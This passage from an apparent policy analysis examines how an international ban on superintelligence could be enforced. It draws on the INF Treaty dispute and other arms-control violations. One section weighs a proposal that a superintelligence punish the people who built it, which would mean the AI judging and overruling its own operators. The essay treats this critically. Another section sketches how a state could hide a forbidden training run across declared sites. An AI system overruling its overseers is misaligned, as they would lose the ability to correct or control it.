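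The two schools also interpret the history of oil pollution at sea differently. For more than 20 years, an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 the regime began to require separate ballast tanks, which reduce discharges but take up cargo space. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school treats this as a success for transparency, while Downs and colleagues emphasise the penalties.

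Both explanations are probably right, because an inspector can check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and a tanker in port is within reach of the authorities. An AI agreement could copy the first advantage by checking chips and data centres. The second is harder to copy, since a state that trains a model on its own chips at home never has to bring them within another state's reach.

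A ban on superintelligence would be an extremely deep treaty for a government that expected to win the race. The managerial standard of acceptable overall compliance suits problems such as pollution, where a few violations do limited harm, but it is a poor fit for this ban because one successful violation could defeat the treaty's purpose. Managerial methods would still be useful for lesser problems, such as a laboratory misreporting its chip use or misunderstanding a rule about new algorithms. Treating every such lapse as a bid for world domination could start the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent.

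The depth of a treaty can also change. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If leaders came to fear superintelligence enough to avoid it even without a ban, a ban would require little of them and need little enforcement. Katzke and Futerman describe such a world. Until then, a ban would have to restrain governments that still wanted to win the race to build it.

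Such governments may not want strong penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders prefer trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when pressure at home becomes intense. A president who wanted to keep the option of a secret AI project would have a similar reason to like the veto that the MIRI draft gives each council member.

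### The bargain before the treaty

Governments also have to agree on terms before there is anything to enforce. Fearon models cooperation in two stages. The states first bargain over two possible deals, each holding out for the one it prefers, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. Concern for the future makes cooperation easier to sustain in the second stage, as in the basic condition above, but it makes agreement harder to reach in the first, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will last a long time.

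He gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and governments discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest version of the bargaining, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. By the same formula, halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the average delay to two years.

A permanent cap on AI training would raise questions of this kind, such as who keeps the lead and how many chips each side may own. Holding out would also be more dangerous than in a trade negotiation, because AI developers would meanwhile keep improving their methods, which would probably shorten the breakout time.

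Fearon sees similar bargaining in the early Cold War. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He knew the arms race was expensive but expected Moscow to concede first. An American government confident of its lead in AI chips could reason the same way about China, while Beijing might prefer to wait until its own chip industry had caught up.

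Doubts about enforcement can also prevent serious bargaining. Fearon argues that governments have no reason to negotiate hard over an agreement's terms if they expect that nobody could enforce it. They may discuss monitoring, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026 fit this prediction, but they could equally be early steps in a serious negotiation. If Fearon is right, credible ways to stop a violator would be useful even before a treaty exists, because they would give governments a reason to negotiate one.

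Promises about inspections are also hard to enforce. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Khrushchev that the United States would not use inspections for spying, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. He had no way to enforce the promise once the inspectors were inside. In an AI agreement, the largest promise might be that the leading state will never use its advantage against the others. Fearon (1995) argued that two states can fail to reach a bargain both would prefer because neither can credibly commit to keep it.

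### Could the AI itself punish the defector?

All the punishments considered so far come from other states, which may be powerless after a successful breakout. David Manheim's *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (October 2026) proposes a broad public agreement, made in advance, that anyone who gains by breaking limits on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence itself would enforce this by refusing to reward the people who built it or by punishing them.

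Manheim argues that an AI system with roughly human values would understand treachery. It would also learn about the agreement from its training data, so its makers could hardly hide the agreement from it. Building a system without such values would be even more foolish. A would-be defector therefore has to worry that victory will be worth little, whichever kind of system it builds.

In the worked example, this threat would reduce W, which other states can no longer affect once the defector has won. To deter a violation, the penalty must also exceed the gain unless the violator is certain to suffer it. If the system had a one-in-four chance of punishing its makers, the penalty would have to be at least four times the gain.

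The threat is hard to believe, however, because the defector would train the system. A system can know about a norm without acting on it, and a government planning to cheat would try to build one that followed its orders. Manheim acknowledges this possibility but calls it disastrous and self-defeating for the creators, because a system that ignores earlier commitments is not trustworthy. But the government might put more trust in a system trained to obey it.

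It is also unclear why a friendly superintelligence would carry out the punishment. By then the breach would have succeeded, and punishment would not undo it. Human courts punish past crimes partly to discourage future ones, but there might be no later race to discourage. The system would also need to establish who cheated first. The defector would probably accuse its rival, and would control much of the evidence the system saw.

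Governments may also dislike the idea because they would have to hope for a system that would judge and overrule the state operating it. Many people want limits on superintelligence precisely because they fear losing control of such a system.

Manheim says his proposal is not sufficient for safety and claims only that it would shift incentives at least marginally. In the worked example, a marginal shift would be enough to deter defection at q = 0.2, where defection is worth only 0.2 more than cooperation. At q = 0.5, a defector certain that it could otherwise control its system would be deterred only if it believed there was a 27% chance that the system would turn a prize of 100 into a loss of 100. A government that had trained its system to obey would be unlikely to put the chance that high.

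## Why did the INF Treaty end after a violation was detected?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted 31 years, and its text set no penalty for violations. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

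Each side's inspectors could visit only sites listed in the treaty, such as missile bases and storage depots, and keep a permanent watch outside one assembly plant. These inspections ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. From then on, each government had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Russia began the disputed tests about seven years later.

A party with a complaint could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, where the two sides could discuss it but neither could outvote the other. A party could also withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice under the usual supreme-interests clause.

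### How Russia hid the missile

The treaty let both sides test naval and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, told reporters in November 2018 how Russia had exploited this rule (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia first flew a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range land missile. Together, these tests let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Coats thought Russia also expected its work on permitted cruise missiles, which it tested at the same site, to help hide the violation.

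American analysts therefore had to establish that both kinds of test involved the same missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official who led the talks with Russia, told Congress in 2015 that the government had known about cruise missile tests in 2008. The government learned only later in the series of tests that the missile was ground-launched.

### Eleven years from first test to exit

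The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. In July 2014 the State Department publicly found Russia in violation in its annual report on arms control compliance. The department did not identify the missile or give its evidence, and it added little in the next two annual reports. Russia denied the charge, complained about the lack of detail, and said it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed.

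Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. The Trump administration published the missile's name, 9M729, in November 2017, and Russia then admitted that it existed but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said it had covered less than 480 km in a maximum-range test.

NATO was slow to endorse the American finding. In October 2018 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that the allies considered a violation "the most plausible assessment." On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers stated without qualification that the 9M729 violated the treaty, six weeks after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave it. Also on 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply before the United States suspended its own obligations.

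| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins the tests | |
| Late 2011 | US administration briefs Congress | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | Washington complains privately to Russia | About 1.5 years |
| July 2014 | State Department publishes its finding | 14 months |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 2 years 5 months |
| November 2017 | Washington names the missile | 11 months |
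| December 2018 | NATO endorses the finding | About 1 year |
| February 2019 | Washington suspends its obligations and gives notice; Russia suspends too | 2 months |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends | 6 months |

Intelligence work explains much, but perhaps not all, of the delay before 2013. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the Senate debate on New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. After July 2014, the delay was mostly political. The United States took three years and five months to announce its first package of penalties, and Russia deployed the missile in the meantime.

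The delay in Fearon's sense, which includes both detection and response, was about nine years, from the first tests to the penalties of December 2017. But Russia gained less than nine years of delay would suggest, because a missile still in testing has little military use. The 9M729 had been in service for only a year when Washington announced the penalties.

### Russia's counter-charges and the January 2019 offer

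Russia, in turn, accused the United States of three violations. One accusation was that the modified ballistic missiles the United States used as targets in missile defence tests were banned under the treaty. US officials replied that the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons.

Russia's second charge was that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, which is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The United States replied that a drone returns to base after releasing its weapons, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself.

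Russia's most awkward complaint was about the MK-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania, because US warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from launchers of the same family. American officials said the land version lacked the software and equipment to do this. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned system, but thought it could be hard to persuade Russia of this, since the treaty did not require the land and ship versions to look different.

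In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the forbidden range if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, which nobody could determine by looking at the missile. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting infrastructure under verification.

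Eight days later Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was longer than a permitted model because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away. The display could not have established the missile's range, but the United States also gave up a chance to answer Russia's complaint about the launchers when it refused the exchange.

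The public still can't check the American case independently, but the evidence favors it. The allies endorsed it after several years of briefings, and Coats said Russia had never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. Russia had also declined to acknowledge the missile until Washington published its name.

### What Washington tried

Talks achieved little because Russia would not admit that there was anything to discuss. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that the talks had still been useful, since Russia knew the world was watching and had not deployed the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later.

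The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time since 2000, and again in December 2017. Russia had to attend because the United States had called the meetings, but nothing obliged it to agree. At the second meeting, both sides said the treaty remained important, and Russia again denied breaking it.

On 8 December 2017, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's signing, the United States announced economic penalties against organisations that had helped develop or build the 9M729 missile. Russia had already been under Western sanctions over Ukraine for more than three years, so penalties on a few more organisations were unlikely to change its plans.

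The Pentagon would also begin research on its own conventional ground-launched missile. Research was legal as long as the United States did not test or produce the missile. Washington promised to drop both measures if Russia complied.

This threat was better designed than the Obama administration's. In December 2015 a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, had told Congress that the military investments then under way would continue whether or not Russia returned to compliance. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, that removed much of the incentive to comply. But the new offer came after Russia had deployed the missile, and Trump announced the American withdrawal only ten months later. That was a short trial, given that the Soviet Union had taken seven years to start dismantling an illegal radar that the United States detected in 1983.

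### Which explanation fits the record?

One explanation is that the punishment was too weak. In 1979 NATO had responded to new Soviet SS-20 missiles by planning to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. The Soviet negotiators walked out when deployment began in late 1983. They returned in March 1985, and by 1987 Moscow had agreed to give up the whole category of missiles. Many analysts think it agreed because of the American missiles, which could have reached Soviet command centres within minutes.

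The response to the 9M729 was much milder. The United States had started research on a new missile but had found no ally willing to host it. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe and said the alliance would not "mirror what Russia does." They had good reasons, since millions of Europeans had protested against the deployments of the 1980s. But they also told Russia, five weeks before the treaty ended, that it would not face the response it had most reason to fear. Nobody can know whether a harsher threat would have worked. When newspapers reported in 2015 that American missiles might return to Europe, one Russian legislator talked about retaliation rather than compliance.

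Another explanation is secrecy. The United States withheld its proof for years, which let Russia complain that it was being accused without evidence and may have slowed the allies' response. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the two-launcher trick helps explain why the Obama administration published no "smoking gun," because the case rested on combining different tests, not on one incriminating flight. Washington probably also wanted to protect its sources. Coats said Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the Americans had detected the missile.

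NATO's unqualified endorsement came days after Coats described the tests in public, which suggests that a fuller account helped. Yet Russia didn't change course once the allies were united. This is an imperfect test, because Trump had already said he would leave the treaty, but secrecy looks more like a cause of delay than of failure. A State Department report with more background on the violation came out 20 days after the treaty ended, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*.

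A third possibility is that Russia had already decided it no longer wanted the treaty. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out Washington about leaving in 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of specialist articles and podcasts. In 2007 he told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could counter missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year, Putin threatened to leave over American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Russia also proposed, with American support, opening the treaty to every state with missiles of the kind it banned, but no other state joined.

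Older grievances also contributed. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* describes lingering resentment in the Russian military that Mikhail Gorbachev had given up the SS-23, a missile with an operational range below the treaty's 500 km minimum.

Russia could have legally withdrawn on six months' notice and then built the missile. Coats believed that it cheated instead because it wanted to keep the United States bound while it quietly built its own force. An open withdrawal would have freed the Americans at once and put the blame on Moscow. This is an intelligence agency's judgement about motive, but it fits the chronology, including Russia's efforts to disguise the tests and its repeated claims to support the treaty.

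The last explanation concerns China, which had not joined the treaty and was free to build intermediate-range missiles. Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that Trump cited both Russia's violation and China's arsenal when he announced that he intended to "terminate" the agreement. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had earlier urged Washington to use the Russian breach as an opportunity to withdraw. Supporters of withdrawal wanted land-based missiles in Asia because Chinese attacks could disable air bases and the navy already had too much to do. Critics replied that ships and aircraft could strike the same targets, and that Asian allies might not accept the missiles.

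Russia probably broke the treaty because it wanted the 9M729 missile, and kept breaking it because the penalties were late and small. Concern about China helps explain why Washington stopped trying to save the treaty, though it can't explain the Russian violation or the failure of the talks before 2017. The United States had other ways to put pressure on Russia, such as adding sea- and air-launched missiles, which the treaty allowed. Withdrawing did little to counter the 9M729 quickly, but the United States had to withdraw if it wanted to deploy ground-launched missiles in Asia.

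Withdrawal was an odd way to punish Russia. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had warned Congress that Russia might welcome an American exit, and had advised against any response Moscow would see as a reward. Woolf (2019) reports in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* that two Democratic members of the House, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, called withdrawal a "free pass for violating" the treaty. Supporters replied, fairly, that after more than five years of failed diplomacy, the treaty constrained only the United States. Withdrawal ended that unfair constraint, but it did not make Russia regret its violation.

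### After the treaty

Leaving the treaty allowed the United States to build the missiles it had banned, but none were ready to field. In March 2019 the Pentagon expected to need about 18 months after its first test to field a ground-launched cruise missile, and at least five years for a ballistic missile. It had not yet asked any ally to host the missiles.

Russia said it would not deploy missiles of this class as long as the United States kept its own out of the regions concerned. NATO saw little value in this moratorium because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American long-range missiles would be periodically deployed to Germany from 2026. Putin replied that Russia would consider itself free of the moratorium if the missiles arrived, according to TRT World's *Putin to restart mid-range nuke production if US deploys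 missiles to Europe*. He also complained that the United States had taken its new Typhon launcher to Denmark and the Philippines for exercises.

Russia's foreign ministry declared the moratorium over in August 2025, before any American missiles had reached Germany under the plan. By early 2026 the Kremlin said that the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, was on combat duty in Belarus. President Alexander Lukashenko said his country could host up to ten of the systems, according to Inquisitr's *Putin Pushes Nuclear Missiles to Europe’s Edge*. *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026) reports that Russia also moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May.

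That same month the United States cancelled the German deployment, which would have included Tomahawks and a hypersonic weapon called Dark Eagle. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) traces the decision to a quarrel between Trump and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran. Şimşek (2026), in *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany*, cites a Politico report that gives two further reasons: American officials feared Russian retaliation, and the war had depleted their missile stocks. If that report is right, Russia's threats influenced the United States more than American threats had influenced Russia.

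European governments are now trying to build their own missiles. Most of these are due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026). The most ambitious project, a German-British family of missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km, may take much longer. Anadolu Agency's *How Germany plans to fill deterrence gap after US shelves Tomahawk deployment* reports that many experts expect nothing before 2035, although a senior German officer hopes for earlier results.

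New missile limits remain a distant prospect. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry warned that American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would destroy the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). European diplomats told the Financial Times in November that their governments were ready to discuss limits on missile deployments with Moscow, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). But nobody had scheduled talks, and it was unclear whether Russia would accept European participation, according to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times*.

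Seven years after the treaty ended, Russia had more of the banned missiles in Europe, and Germany was still waiting for a response to them. In Iklé's terms, the American withdrawal did not restore the military balance in Europe, let alone punish Russia. The freedom to deploy launchers such as Typhon in Asia may be useful to the United States, but it gave Russia no reason to regret the breach.

### What carries over to limits on AI

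Russia's test programme combined activities that looked legal separately into something the treaty forbade. A state could do the same with AI by training a model up to the permitted limit at a declared site, then continuing the training elsewhere on chips it had reported as serving ordinary users. Inspectors who checked each site separately might find nothing wrong, so they would need the right to compare records across sites for as long as the ban lasted. INF inspections had ended before Russia's tests began, but inspectors might have missed the 9M729 anyway because they could visit only listed sites.

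The INF Treaty's dispute procedure let the accused party block every conclusion, which gives a violator time to finish its work. The council in the MIRI draft has the same weakness. An AI agreement between the United States and China would also face the INF Treaty's other problem if a third country outside the agreement began to catch up. Either party might then want to leave even if the other was complying.

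The INF violation was easier to handle than an AI violation would be. It developed slowly, with about eight years between the first tests and deployment, and the United States could tolerate the result. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage." NATO already had aircraft and ships that could strike Russian targets. A forbidden training run might produce results sooner, and the injured states might be unable to tolerate them.

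Leaving the treaty, as the United States did, would be a far more dangerous response to a violation with AI. When the United States left the INF Treaty to build the kind of missiles Russia had built, the worst likely result was a familiar arms race, expensive and risky. If a government responded to a forbidden training run by leaving an AI treaty and starting its own run, it would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. If the danger is loss of control, a second project adds to it. A threat to race is also hard to believe when it comes from a government that thinks superintelligence could kill its own citizens. A government without that fear could make the threat credibly, but it might also welcome the excuse to race.

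The MIRI draft largely rules out this remedy, because a member must give up its large chip clusters before leaving and would then lack the hardware to race. An injured state that wanted to preserve the ban would instead need a way to stop the violator's work while still obeying the limits itself.

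## What happened to other states caught breaking arms control rules?

Six other cases show what can happen after governments catch a state breaking an arms control rule. They involve a Soviet radar, Syria's chemical weapons, and the nuclear programmes of Libya, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The Soviet Union and Libya gave up their banned projects. Iraq stopped too, but the United States invaded it twelve years later. North Korea, Syria and Iran each accepted a settlement that worked for some years and then broke down.

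In the nuclear cases, the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for inspections. The agency cannot punish violators. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can only report them to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force.

### Krasnoyarsk and Libya

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could also help guide defensive missiles. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States complained that year and made its accusation public in January 1984. The Soviet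 Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space.

The Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit its unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in September 1987 and stopped construction a month later. It offered to dismantle the radar if the United States gave up upgrades to its own radars in Greenland and Britain, but the United States refused. In August 1988 the Reagan administration said it would conclude no new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the demand about the American radars in September 1989 and admitted a month later that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Demolition began in 1990. The United States had threatened only to withhold a new treaty, but Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty more than he wanted the radar.

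Libya belonged to the NPT but secretly bought a bomb design and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. British and American intelligence services were watching the network. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their weapons programmes. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons on 19 December, and American aircraft began removing the nuclear equipment the next month.

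The invasion of Iraq probably frightened Gaddafi, but it can't fully explain why he disarmed, because Libyan envoys had offered to discuss chemical weapons as early as 1999. He also wanted to end the sanctions and isolation that his support for terrorism had brought on Libya, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. The disarmament was nearly complete, but after rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO aircraft, the new government found chemical shells that he had hidden.

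### Iraq stopped, and war followed

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was an NPT member, the reactor was under IAEA inspection, and the agency had not found a violation. Iraq then began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited only the sites Iraq declared, and neither they nor Western intelligence grasped how large the programme was until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

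The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept sanctions in place until it did. UN inspectors could go almost anywhere and destroy what they found. In June 1991 they photographed trucks driving off with enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Over the next few years, the inspectors dismantled what was left of the nuclear programme.

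But Iraq had also destroyed many of its weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. It had lied repeatedly and did not admit making biological weapons until 1995. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the four days of American and British bombing that MIRI's drafters cite as a precedent. They returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programme, but the United States invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

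An enforcer must therefore be able to tell when a violation has ended, as well as when one has begun. This could be harder with AI, because a government that halted a forbidden training run could hand over the chips but would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

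The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate South Korea. That October, it signed a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, although the oil often arrived late and nobody finished the reactors.

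In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day of notice. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Much harsher sanctions followed after five more tests, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

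Syria had never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it used the nerve agent sarin against Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus, in August 2013. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol, did ban it from using such weapons in war. President Obama threatened air strikes, and twenty-four days after the attack the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and surrender its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 foreign ships had taken the last of them away. Air strikes could hardly have achieved this, since hitting the chemical stores might have released their contents.

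But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces were already attacking towns with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, and in April 2017 they used sarin again. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base. It struck again in 2018, with Britain and France, after another chemical attack. Russia vetoed UN sanctions and blocked the renewal of the UN-backed investigation that had found the Syrian government responsible. The convention's members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights. Reports of new attacks became rare after 2018, but by then the government had won back much of the country, so it is unclear how much the strikes contributed.

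### Iran from exposure to war

An exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The monitoring cost only €10.4 million a year (IAEA, 2025).

The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept to the deal's limits at first, then broke more of them as the sanctions tightened. It began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons normally require, while insisting that its programme was peaceful.

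On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The concerns behind the finding had by then been outstanding for more than six years, according to a statement to the board that the UK government published as *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give the country time to change course. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Davenport (2025) notes in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that neither country presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American and Iranian negotiators had been about to hold a sixth round of talks.

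In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal. They acted because Iran had not resumed full cooperation with the IAEA, accounted for its enriched uranium or entered direct talks with Washington, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran responded by halting an inspections agreement it had signed in Cairo earlier that month.

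A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after a round of indirect US–Iranian talks in Geneva. A truce agreed in April did not last. In July American intelligence analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged new penalties unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

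### What inspectors can no longer check

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the most detailed public account of what remains, lists damage to an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that had held nuclear material. Iran says the strikes also hit a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the agency had never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is.

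The IAEA also does not know what happened to the uranium. It estimates that on the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It believes roughly half was in tunnels at Isfahan. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that American weapons could not destroy the deeply buried facilities there, according to a CNN report that Davenport cites. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, and the IAEA asked to inspect the site. Iran refused, citing the attacks.

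Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have not entered any of the bombed sites since then. Iran let them into some undamaged facilities in late 2025, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. The agency can't say how much enriched uranium or how many centrifuges Iran has, or whether enrichment has stopped.

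Iran blames its attackers for the lack of inspections. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Western governments reply that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out, and the IAEA maintains that Iran can't suspend its obligations under any circumstances. But Iran's fear is understandable, since an accurate account of where it keeps its uranium would also show attackers where to strike.

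An AI treaty could have the same problem. Inspectors would need to know where a country kept its chips, and the MIRI draft would let other members bomb chip clusters, so a government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to expel the inspectors. The draft asks members not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the first bombs.

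### Do strikes delay a weapons programme?

Estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 varied widely. An early US military intelligence assessment put the setback at perhaps a few months, the Pentagon later estimated one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission claimed "many years." Some of these estimates measured different things. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that rebuilding a whole nuclear programme and making one bomb can take very different amounts of time.

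Before the strikes, US agencies believed Iran would need about three to six months to build a single bomb. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two more months of war, partly because the new American strikes had focused on other targets.

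Taking the middle of each range, the strikes lengthened Iran's breakout time by about six months. But governments can respond only after they detect an attempt, so the time they have is the breakout time minus the time detection takes. Before the strikes, if near-daily inspections had revealed an attempt within two weeks, governments would have had about four months to act. Without inspections, they would have more time than that only if intelligence services could detect an attempt in less than about six and a half months. They may well be able to, since Israel and the United States have repeatedly shown how much they know about Iran. Even so, the strikes gained governments less time to respond than the estimates suggest.

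The estimates also don't measure whether Iran now wants a bomb more than it did. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may be strengthening the case for one inside Iran. Iraq's reaction to the Osirak strike is the best-studied evidence that this can happen. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, though by a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons.

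Israeli analysts tend to be more positive about military strikes. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* argues that events after the attacks on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor delayed both programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. This is true, but the strikes didn't cause those events. Iraq's programme ended because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Syria fell into civil war four years after losing its reactor.

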